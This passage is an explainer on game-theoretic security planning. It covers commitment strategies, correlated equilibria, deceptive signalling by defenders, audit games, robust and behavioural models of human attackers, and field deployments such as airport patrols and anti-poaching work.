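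If the defender commits to guarding the first pair with probability $q$, the attacker expects $5-3q$ from target 1 and $4-q$ from target 2, which are equal when $q=1/2$. The defender chooses this rate, the attacker strikes target 1, and the payoffs are (3.5, 9.5). Both sides do better than under simultaneous play. The defender can secure this result because guarding the pair slightly less than half the time makes target 1 strictly more attractive.

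The plan requires the guard to spend half its time at targets that nobody will attack. Without commitment, the defender would move the guard back to target 1, where it is worth 1 more. The attacker would expect this and strike target 2 instead.

### When a commitment strategy is also a Nash strategy

A defender may not know whether the attacker has been watching. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this doesn't affect the choice of strategy if the attacker strikes only one target and if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Under these conditions, every strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

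To see why, suppose a commitment strategy let the attacker get more than the minimax payoff $v$. The defender could instead start from a minimax strategy and remove some coverage from the targets the attacker preferred under the original plan, until each was worth slightly more than $v$ to the attacker. These would again be the attacker's best targets, but they would have more coverage than under the original plan, since each would be worth less to the attacker. The defender would be better off whichever of them the attacker chose, so the original plan could not have been optimal.

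Even when the strategies coincide, the payoffs can differ greatly. Suppose the guard in the last example can also cover target 2 alone. The defender then does best to guard target 2 all the time and target 1 two thirds of the time, which makes each worth 3 to the attacker. An attacker who sees this strikes target 1, and the payoffs are (3, 9⅔). The same coverage is a Nash strategy, but in that equilibrium the attacker strikes target 2 and the payoffs are (3, −2). The defender can use this strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching, but does much better if the attacker is.

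The conditions hold for the checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, where each checkpoint covers one place. They don't naturally hold for air marshals, who have to fly complete round trips. A marshal could in principle act as an ordinary passenger on one flight, but the attacker would have to believe that the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking.

Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often the strategies differ when the conditions fail by generating 1,000 random games with 10 targets for each combination of settings. They varied the number of guards, the number of simultaneous attacks, and the number and size of the groups that a guard could choose from. For each game, they computed a strong Stackelberg strategy and then used a linear program to check whether any attacker strategy would form a Nash equilibrium with it.

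| Attacks | Targets covered by each guard | Commitment strategy not a Nash strategy |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | Never, as the theorem requires |
| One | Two or three | Generally under 6% of games, falling to zero as the number of groups grows |
| Two or three | One, two or three | Many games, across a wide range of settings |

The result for a single attack is reassuring for air marshals, who usually cover two flights and can choose from many possible pairs. But it comes from random payoffs, and such conflicts may be more or less common with the payoffs of real targets.

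### Why several attacks make a difference

A visible guard can protect a target by reducing the harm from an attack or by sending the attacker elsewhere. When the players move simultaneously, the guard's position can't influence the attacker's choice, so only the reduction in harm counts. Another of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples shows how this makes the defender's strategy under commitment differ from its strategy in simultaneous play when an attacker strikes two of three targets and the defender can guard one.

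| Target | Attacker's payoff if unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded | Defender's payoff if guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| **2** | 4 | 2 | −10 | −9 |
| **3** | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker always strikes target 1. A guard there reduces the defender's loss by 2, more than at either of the other targets, so the guard stays at target 1 in the Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the attacker strikes both target 1 and target 2, and the payoffs are (9, −10).

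With commitment, the defender divides its guard equally between targets 1 and 2. Target 2 is then worth 3 to the attacker, the same as target 3, so the defender can steer the second attack to target 3 by covering target 2 slightly more. The payoffs are about (8.5, −2). Commitment raises the defender's payoff by 8, but this time it makes the attacker worse off.

Korzhyk and colleagues also propose a model for a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker will see its strategy. The attacker observes it with probability $o$. If a commitment strategy is also a Nash strategy, it is an equilibrium strategy in this model for every value of $o$. Otherwise, the right strategy may depend on $o$.

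In the four-target game where commitment helped both sides, the threshold is low. A defender who planned to guard the first pair half the time could guard it all the time instead. This would gain 1/2 if the attacker wasn't watching, but it would lose 11.5 if the attacker was, because the attack would move from target 1 to target 2. The commitment strategy therefore remains an equilibrium strategy if

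$$11.5\,o\ge0.5(1-o),$$

which means that $o$ is at least 1/24. A chance of about 4% that the attacker is watching is enough.

### Commitment compared with a mediator

A mediator could also help the players coordinate. The mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately recommends one to each player. If neither player gains by disobeying, the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which each player's recommendation reveals nothing about the other's.

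In the game of Chicken, for example, the mediator could toss a coin to decide which driver yields. The driver told to yield knows that the other will stand firm, and prefers losing 1 to losing 9 in a crash. The driver told to stand firm gets 1 and has no reason to yield. Each driver averages 0, better than the −1/9 from the mixed equilibrium. But a defender who could commit to standing firm would always get 1.

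Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In some games, the leader's payoff depends on how ties are broken, and the possible payoffs form an interval. In generic games, which lack such ties, the leader has only one possible payoff.

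Committing publicly to a mixed strategy gives the defender at least as high a payoff as any correlated equilibrium, provided the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. When the mediator tells the attacker to strike target $i$, the attacker can work out the probability of each defender action. Call this mixture $\delta_i$. The attacker is willing to obey, so striking $i$ is a best reply to $\delta_i$. If the defender publicly committed to $\delta_i$, the attacker would therefore strike $i$ or another target that the defender liked at least as much. The defender's payoff in the correlated equilibrium is an average of its payoffs from $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and so on, so the defender can commit to one that gives it at least that average.

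Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011) reach the same result through linear programming in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*. The standard method solves a separate linear program for each possible reply by the follower. Conitzer and Korzhyk merge these into a single program that finds the best correlated strategy a leader could commit to.

The guarantee covers only the leader. In Chicken, if the defender commits to standing firm, the other driver gets −1, which is less than he would get from the coin toss or the mixed equilibrium.

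### Revealing part of the truth

So far the defender has announced its probabilities but kept the result of each draw secret. Earlier researchers mostly studied whether and how to hide security secrets, partly because attackers may infer from visible protection that a target is valuable. In *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues (2015) showed that the defender can sometimes gain by revealing part of the result after the attacker has chosen a target but before the attack.

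Their example has slightly too few air marshals to deter an attack. There are 20 identical flights and 9 marshals, so each flight has a marshal with probability 0.45. With the attacker's payoff listed first, an attack gives (1, −2) if there is no marshal and (−1, 1) if there is one, and staying away gives (0, 0). The attacker expects $0.55-0.45=0.10$ from an attack, which is barely better than staying away, so it attacks. The defender then expects a much larger loss, $0.45-2\times0.55=-0.65$.

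Now suppose the captain can announce that a marshal is on board. The captain always does so when it is true, and also on 9 of every 11 flights without a marshal. The attacker knows this policy.

| | Marshal on board | No marshal |
|---|---|---|
| **Captain makes the announcement** | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **Captain says nothing** | 0 | 0.10 |

After an announcement, the chance of a marshal is one half, so an attack is worth 0 and the attacker can be persuaded to give up. If the captain says nothing, the attacker knows there is no marshal and attacks. The average payoffs are (0.10, −0.20), so the defender avoids more than two thirds of its loss without hiring anyone.

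The policy relies on mixing true warnings with false ones. If the captain made the announcement on every flight, it would carry no information and the attacker would ignore it. If the captain made it on every guarded flight and no others, the defender would do worse than with no announcements at all, because the attacker would attack every unguarded flight it boarded and never a guarded one.

| Flights on which the captain announces a marshal | Payoffs (attacker, defender) |
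|---|---|
| None | (0.10, −0.65) |
| All guarded flights and 9/11 of the others | (0.10, −0.20) |
| All guarded flights and 7/11 of the others | (0.20, −0.40) |
| Guarded flights only | (0.55, −1.10) |

With the third policy, both sides do better than without announcements. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed level of coverage, the attacker never loses from such signals, because it could always ignore them. If the defender signals in the way that is best for itself, the attacker gains nothing either. So the attacker gains only when the defender reveals more than it needs to. However, the theorem assumes the same coverage with and without signals, and a defender who can signal may also want to move its guards.

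### When signalling cannot help

Signalling never helps the defender in a zero-sum security game, because of what the defender loses by using false warnings. Let $A^u$ and $A^c$ be the attacker's payoffs from an unguarded and a guarded target, and $D^u$ and $D^c$ the defender's. Suppose that $A^u$ is positive, $A^c$ is negative and both sides get 0 if the attacker stays away.

For each unguarded target where a warning prevents an attack, the defender must also warn the attacker away from $A^u/(-A^c)$ guarded targets, or the warning won't be convincing. This prevents a loss of $-D^u$ but gives up the chance to catch the attacker, which is worth $D^c$ at each guarded target. If the attacker would otherwise strike, warnings therefore help the defender when

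$$-D^u>D^c\,\frac{A^u}{-A^c}.$$

In the air-marshal example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. In a zero-sum game, $D^u=-A^u$ and $D^c=-A^c$, so the left and right sides both equal $A^u$ and the defender gains nothing.

The defender can also use signals to attract an attacker who would otherwise stay away. Suppose the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1 if the target is unguarded, while the attacker loses 1 and the defender gains 2 if it is guarded. With coverage of 0.4, the attacker strikes and both players average 0.2. Raising coverage to 0.6 deters the attack but leaves both worse off, with payoffs of 0.

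A defender with coverage of 0.6 can do better by warning the attacker one third of the time when a guard is present. Without a warning, the target is equally likely to be guarded or unguarded, and the attacker is just willing to strike. The attacker still averages 0, but the defender gets $0.4\times2-0.4\times1=0.4$. A company might use a decoy computer this way if catching an intruder were worth more to it than the decoy.

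Let $\bar A$ be the attacker's average payoff from an attack without signals. Xu and colleagues cover warnings and lures with one condition. The defender gains from signalling exactly when

$$\bar A\,(D^cA^u-A^cD^u)<0.$$

The part in brackets is always zero in a zero-sum game. It is negative when the defender prefers to avoid attacks and positive when the defender prefers to attract them.

If the defender uses the best signals, covering a target more never makes it worse off, unlike in the example without signals. This property lets Xu and colleagues find the best coverage with a set of linear programs, so adding signals doesn't make the problem fundamentally harder. In simulations of more than 20,000 random games, signalling improved the defender's results, especially in games where the standard strategy gave it a negative payoff.

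The method depends on the defender being honest about its policy. Once the attacker has boarded an unguarded flight, the defender would always like to issue a warning, but if it did so every time, future attackers would stop believing the warnings. The attacker must also be unable to tell for itself whether a marshal is on board. Xu and colleagues leave open what happens if the attacker can collect signals from several targets before choosing one.

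Their model also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs. *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry* (2022) drops this assumption. Its defender knows which action the random draw selected but doesn't know the attacker's payoffs, so each side has information the other lacks.

### Collecting information before using the guards

A defender can also improve its position by learning about the attack before deciding where to use its resources. Liu and Shen (2026), in *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games*, study an auditor who announces a two-stage plan. The other player chooses which record to tamper with, then the auditor looks for clues and uses the results to help decide which records to audit fully. The initial investigation may miss a violation or raise a false alarm.

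Suppose an auditor can fully audit one of ten identical records on average. Without clues, each violation has a 10% chance of detection. Now suppose the auditor first investigates all ten, and a violation leaves a clue half the time, with no false alarms. If the auditor always audits a record with a clue and audits each of the others with probability 1/19, it still performs one audit on average. The chance of detection rises to $1/2+1/2\times1/19$, or about 53%. False alarms would reduce this benefit by diverting audits to records without violations.

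A full plan must specify what to do after every combination of clues, and there are $2^n$ combinations for $n$ records. Liu and Shen therefore also study simpler plans in which the decision to audit a record depends only on whether that record produced a clue. They prove that at least one of the best plans of this kind audits every record that produced a clue, and give a fast algorithm for finding such a plan. In their experiments, even a small investigation budget significantly improved the auditor's payoff.

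## When a zero-sum model is good enough

A defender has to know what an attacker wants in order to steer them with commitment or signals. A defender who doesn't know may prefer a zero-sum model, which assumes the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible. The usual argument is that a defender who prepares for such an attacker will do at least as well against any other. The argument also assumes that this guarantee is worth more than anything the defender could gain by estimating the attacker's real aims.

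### A zero-sum model of security spending

Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, explain why they chose a zero-sum game. Their model helps small and medium-sized companies spend a limited security budget. The attacker buys ready-made tools online and picks a target $t$. The defender picks a level $l$ at which to apply a security measure, such as scanning for vulnerabilities. The expected damage is

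$$S(l,t)=I(t)\,T(t)\,[1-E(l,t)],$$

where $I$ is the harm from a successful attack, $T$ is a score for the threat to that target, and $E$ is the measure's effectiveness. The measure also has an indirect cost, for example because it slows down staff. The defender wants to keep the total of damage and indirect cost low, and the attacker wants to make it high.

Fielder and colleagues argue that a non-zero-sum game would need a specific threat model, because criminals, activists and spies have different goals and costs. They didn't want to assume which of these would attack, so they used a zero-sum game, for which the minimax theorem gives the defender an upper limit on its average losses.

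The attacker's gain rarely equals the defender's loss, since a thief might sell stolen data for a tenth of what it is worth to the company. A zero-sum model still gives the same equilibrium if the attacker's payoff is a rescaled and shifted version of the defender's loss. This is true of a thief who sells everything at the same discount, but not of one who wants credit card numbers and has no use for the product designs that the company values most.

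The other objection is that the attacker gains nothing from the defender's indirect costs. Fielder and colleagues reply by assuming that these costs are a rescaled version of the damage, which is hard to justify. A simpler answer is that the indirect costs depend only on the defender's choice, as security spending does in Wu and Amin's road network, so removing them from the attacker's payoff produces a strategically equivalent game.

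### What the guarantee requires

If $\delta^*$ is the defender's maximin strategy, then for every attacker strategy $\alpha$,

$$U_D(\alpha,\delta^*)\ \ge\ \max_\delta\min_{\alpha'}U_D(\alpha',\delta).$$

The attacker's payoffs don't appear in this inequality, so the guarantee holds whatever they are. But $U_D$ has to be the defender's own payoff. In the three-target game, maximin coverage guarantees the defender 6/11, but solving a zero-sum game built from the attacker's payoffs gives equal coverage, which guarantees only 1/3.

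The threat score in the spending model causes a similar problem, because it can reflect how often attackers have struck a target in the past. Suppose losing one server would cause 10 units of damage and losing another would cause 2, but attackers have struck the second five times as often. With threat scores of 1 and 5, the model rates both servers at 10. If the attacker switches to the first server and strikes it as often as the second, those attacks will do five times as much damage. The model's upper limit doesn't allow for this, because it depends on a guess about the attacker's behaviour.

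The list of possible attacks must also be complete. If the defender overlooks a fourth target where an attack would give it a payoff of −5, it can end up with −5 instead of 6/11. A model that treats every failed attack as harmless will underestimate the damage from a burglar who fails to steal anything but wrecks the office. Overlooking one of the defender's own options is less serious. A company that forgets it could sell a document may miss a profit, but the guarantee still holds, because an extra option cannot lower the best payoff the defender can guarantee.

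The guarantee also limits only the average damage. Under maximin coverage, an attacker who strikes target 3 finds no guard nine times out of eleven. Fielder and colleagues suggest that a company could treat a mixed strategy as a way to divide its devices, with real-time scanning on 30% and regular scanning on the other 70%. But an attacker who can tell the devices apart can pick one with the weaker protection, and the average no longer limits the damage.

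### What the guarantee costs

In the three-target game, every unguarded target is worth 1 to the attacker, while the defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at target 1, 2 or 3, respectively. A defender who knows the attacker's values can announce that it will cover each target about a third of the time, with slightly less coverage at target 3. The attacker then strikes target 3, and the defender averages nearly 3 × 1/3 = 1. A defender who ignores the attacker's values and uses maximin coverage gets 6/11, or about 0.55, which is almost half less.

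However, the better plan is sensitive to small errors. Suppose the defender covers targets 1 and 2 with probability 0.335 each and target 3 with probability 0.33, but slightly misjudges how much the attacker values target 1.

| Attacker's value for target 1 | Attacker expects from target 1 | Attacker expects from target 3 | Target struck | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.00** | 0.665 | 0.670 | 3 | 0.99 |
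| **1.01** | 0.672 | 0.670 | 1 | 0.335 |

An error of 1% costs the defender two thirds of its payoff and leaves it well below the maximin guarantee.

The defender can protect itself by leaving a wider margin. Suppose it knows only that the attacker's value for each unguarded target lies between $1-h$ and $1+h$, and let $c_i$ be the coverage of target $i$. The attacker is certain to prefer target 3 to target 1 if

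$$(1-h)(1-c_3)>(1+h)(1-c_1),$$

and the same condition applies to target 2. If the defender divides the rest of its coverage equally between targets 1 and 2, it can guarantee almost $3(1-3h)/(3-h)$. When $h$ is greater than 1/11, the defender does better to rule out only an attack on target 1. It then sets $2c_2=3c_3$, so that attacks on targets 2 and 3 are equally good for it, and can guarantee almost $6(1-h)/(7+3h)$.

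| Largest possible error in each value | Coverage of targets 1, 2 and 3 (rounded) | Payoff the defender can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| **1%** | 34%, 34%, 32% | 0.97 |
| **5%** | 36%, 36%, 29% | 0.86 |
| **10%** | 38%, 37%, 25% | 0.74 |
| **20%** | 47%, 32%, 21% | 0.63 |
| **29% or more** | 55%, 27%, 18% (maximin) | 0.55 |

The zero-sum model is good enough in this game only if the defender's estimates could be wrong by about 29% or more. With better estimates, the defender can guarantee a higher payoff and still allow for error. The threshold depends on the game. If the defender got the same reward for catching the attacker at any target, the original game would be constant-sum, and knowing the attacker's values would not help the defender do better than maximin.

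### Robust and Bayesian plans

The plans in the table are robust, meaning that they prepare for the worst case within a range. A Bayesian plan instead gives each kind of attacker a probability and maximises the defender's average payoff. Suppose there is a probability $\pi$ that the attacker is a fanatic who always strikes target 1, and otherwise the attacker values all three targets equally. If $\pi$ is less than 3/5, the defender should still cover each target about a third of the time, with slightly less at target 3. It expects 1/3 from the fanatic and almost 1 from the other attacker, which averages

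$$\frac{\pi}{3}+(1-\pi)=1-\frac{2\pi}{3}.$$

With $\pi=0.1$, the defender's expected payoff is about 0.93. If $\pi$ is greater than 3/5, the defender should always guard target 1, for an expected payoff of $\pi$. Either plan averages more than the maximin guarantee if the estimate of $\pi$ is right. But a defender who thinks fanatics are rare and then meets one gets only 1/3.

Bayesian plans can also be hard to compute. Korzhyk and colleagues noted that the algorithms then available were practical only for small security games, because they had to list every possible placement of the guards. Even with the full list, finding the best plan is NP-hard, and so is finding one guaranteed to be close to it.

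A defender may know the attacker's goal better than its capabilities. *A Robust Stackelberg Game for Cyber-Security Investment in Networked Control Systems* (Shukla, An and colleagues, 2021) models an attacker that tries to cut communication between parts of a power grid. The attacker wants to make the grid perform worse and the defender wants to prevent this, so a zero-sum model is reasonable. The defender doesn't know the attacker's resources, so it prepares for the most powerful attacker it can imagine. In simulations based on the New England grid, this defence was feasible unless the defender had far fewer resources than the attacker.

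### Finding out what attackers want

Defenders rarely know an attacker's payoffs exactly, but they may know enough to improve on a worst-case assumption. Korzhyk and colleagues cite work by Keeney and by Rosoff and John, which emphasises that terrorist groups often have different aims from one another, and that these aims are not the exact opposite of the defender's.

John and Rosoff (2014), in *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries*, tested whether outsiders can work out a group's preferences from public information. They chose two animal rights groups that use civil disobedience, because members of such groups, unlike terrorists, would talk to researchers. For each group, a research assistant studied its publications and websites without contacting any members, then listed the group's objectives, weighted them and used them to score possible campaigns. John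 and Rosoff compared the results with those from one member of the group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| **What the member supplied** | Objectives, campaigns, scores and weights | Weights and attitudes to risk only |
| **Campaigns compared** | 4 | 7 |
| **Correlation between the two sets of ratings** | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The first correlation is less impressive than it looks, since two unrelated sets of four ratings would agree this closely about one time in ten. In the second case, the member used the assistant's own scores for each campaign, which made agreement more likely. Both still chose the same campaign, against whaling in the Antarctic, as the best of the seven.

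In both cases the assistants gave too little weight to media attention. The first group's member gave it 41% of the total weight, while the assistant gave it 18%. John and Rosoff suspect that political groups don't advertise their desire for publicity. Their method may therefore work for groups that explain themselves in public, if analysts look for aims those groups would rather not admit. It is less useful against a ransomware gang that publishes little, though such a gang's interest in money is easier to guess.

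*Modeling Adversary Beliefs and Motivations*, from the terrorism risk research centre CREATE, describes a related method in which experts assess a terrorist leader's objectives. It represents uncertainty about the leader's priorities as probabilities, which a Bayesian model could use directly.

### How people choose targets

Even a defender who knows the attacker's payoffs may not be able to predict the attack, because people make mistakes. In a zero-sum game, a mistake by the attacker can't hurt a defender who uses a minimax strategy, but when the game is not zero-sum, the same mistake can hurt both sides.

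Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) studied this in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, using experiments in which 218 people played 2,960 games. In the main experiment, engineering students tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors, three of which had a pirate on guard. The students knew the payoffs for both sides. Some saw no earlier guard placements, some saw 5 or 20, and some were told the exact placement probabilities. Each point was worth 15 cents.

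With one set of payoffs, the standard Stackelberg strategy would have earned the defender 0.39 against a perfectly rational attacker. But even when the students playing the attacker knew the exact probabilities, only 12.5% chose the door that gave the defender this payoff, and the defender averaged −2.19. Maximin would have been better, because it guaranteed the defender at least −1.63 at every door. A strategy that allowed for attackers who picked any door within 2.5 points of the best one, and who thought the guards were spread more evenly than they were, averaged −0.33. With a different set of payoffs, where students' mistakes hurt the defender less, the standard strategy beat maximin when students knew the probabilities.

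Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, ran a similar game with online workers. They tested ten defender strategies on each of seven sets of payoffs, with 80 to 91 people playing each game. The most successful strategies relied on quantal response, a model in which people usually choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. If target $i$ gives the attacker an average payoff of $U_i$, the probability of an attack on it is

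$$q_i=\frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}.$$

A higher $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes. With $\lambda=0.55$, which Yang and colleagues estimated from earlier games, people are about 1.7 times as likely to attack a target if it is worth one more point.

All three strategies based on a model of how people choose earned the defender more on average against these participants than maximin did. This held in all seven sets of payoffs, and every difference was statistically significant. Maximin generally did best against whichever participant was worst for the defender, so its guaranteed minimum payoff can be useful to a defender who fears one particular kind of attacker.

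A defender can also allow for an attacker's mistakes without predicting them. Pita, John and colleagues did this with a method called MATCH in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. If an attacker makes a mistake that costs it 2 points, for example, MATCH may limit the defender's loss from that mistake to 2 points as well. MATCH outperformed the original quantal response strategy in tests with more than 100 sets of payoffs.

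*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) then improved the behavioural model. Its simulated attacker judges each target by a weighted sum of coverage, reward and penalty instead of by average payoff. The new model's predictions fitted people's choices in 51% of 100 test cases, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. The experiments involved 547 people and 11,102 games. The next table counts statistically significant differences between strategies in each group of 22 games.

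| Participants | Compared with | New model better | Other method better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Online workers, 8 targets** | MATCH | 13 | 1 |
| **Intelligence experts, 8 targets** | MATCH | 6 | 3 |
| **Intelligence experts, 8 targets** | Strategy for a perfectly rational attacker | 19 | 0 |
| **Online workers, 24 targets** | MATCH | 8 | 3 |
| **Online workers, 24 targets, new weights** | MATCH | 11 | 1 |

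The 27 experts were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They made fewer serious mistakes than the online workers (estimated $\lambda$ of 0.91 versus 0.77), but their play still wasn't perfectly rational. The last row shows that new data from the larger game improved the model's results.

These experiments provide good evidence about how people choose when they know the rewards. They can't show what real attackers want, because the researchers set the payoffs. Participants also didn't risk prison or spend months planning, and they couldn't choose not to attack. The experts' results suggest that expertise alone doesn't eliminate mistakes, but a terrorist group that has watched an airport for a year may make fewer mistakes than an expert playing a short game.

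### Evidence from deployed systems

ARMOR has scheduled patrols at Los Angeles airport since 2007, and IRIS has scheduled air marshals since 2009. According to Korzhyk and colleagues, deployed systems use payoffs that are not zero-sum. It is hard to tell whether this choice has prevented any attacks, because terrorist attacks are so rare that an airport could easily go a year without one anyway.

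Fare evasion and ordinary crime are common enough to measure. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues) tests a system that plans patrols on a transit network against fare evasion, crime and terrorism. Its results for fare evasion may not carry over to terrorism, since fare evaders and terrorists have very different aims. Fare inspectors often have to interrupt their schedules to deal with the people they catch, so *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) builds possible interruptions into its plans. Interruptions can undermine a maximin plan as they can any other, because its guarantee holds only if the guards provide the planned coverage.

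*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes another test, a five-month anti-poaching trial in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda. A model rated areas for risk, and rangers patrolled them without knowing the ratings. They found poaching in 38 map cells. They also put more effort into the high-risk areas, which makes it harder to separate where poachers went from where rangers looked. The trial tested predictions of where rangers would find poaching, not whether patrols changed what poachers did.

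On that second question, *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) found that patrols deter poachers and also push some of them into other parts of the park, but it left open how much patrols reduce poaching across a whole park. Where the poachers go next is evidence of their preferences. Rangers can also use this displacement to protect the most valuable habitat, by making it less attractive than areas where poaching does less harm. A maximin plan can't take advantage of this, because it assumes that poachers will always go wherever they do the most damage.

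### Learning from past attacks

When attacks are frequent, the defender can use them to estimate the attacker's behaviour. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) trains a model to raise the defender's payoff, whereas the usual method trains it to predict every attack as accurately as possible. Accuracy matters most where it would change the defence. On data from Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the paper's method generally beat the usual one. Its largest advantage was 33%, after training on 20 games with eight targets each. With fewer than ten such games, the usual method did better.

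More data doesn't always solve the problem. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies a defender who sees information about the situation, such as the time of day, before choosing a strategy. The kind of attacker may depend on that information in an unknown way. If this relationship can take any form, learning is not always possible, so the defender needs some idea of what form it might take.

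The past may also be a poor guide because attackers change. One proof in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) uses an example in which attack intensity takes one of two levels at random in each round. No fixed strategy averages more than 1/4 per attacker, and learning can't improve on this because earlier rounds contain no information about the next one.

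An attacker who knows that the defender is learning has a further reason to be unpredictable. The attacker can pass up a tempting target now so that the defender leaves it exposed later. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) analyses repeated games of this kind, including one in which a defender with one guard faces three possible types of attacker. It also considers a pricing game in which a seller tries to learn what a buyer will pay, and a buyer who accepts a high price today may face high prices tomorrow. A "no learning theorem" applies to this pricing game. Data are therefore easier to interpret when they come from attackers who don't expect to return or don't know that anyone is studying them.
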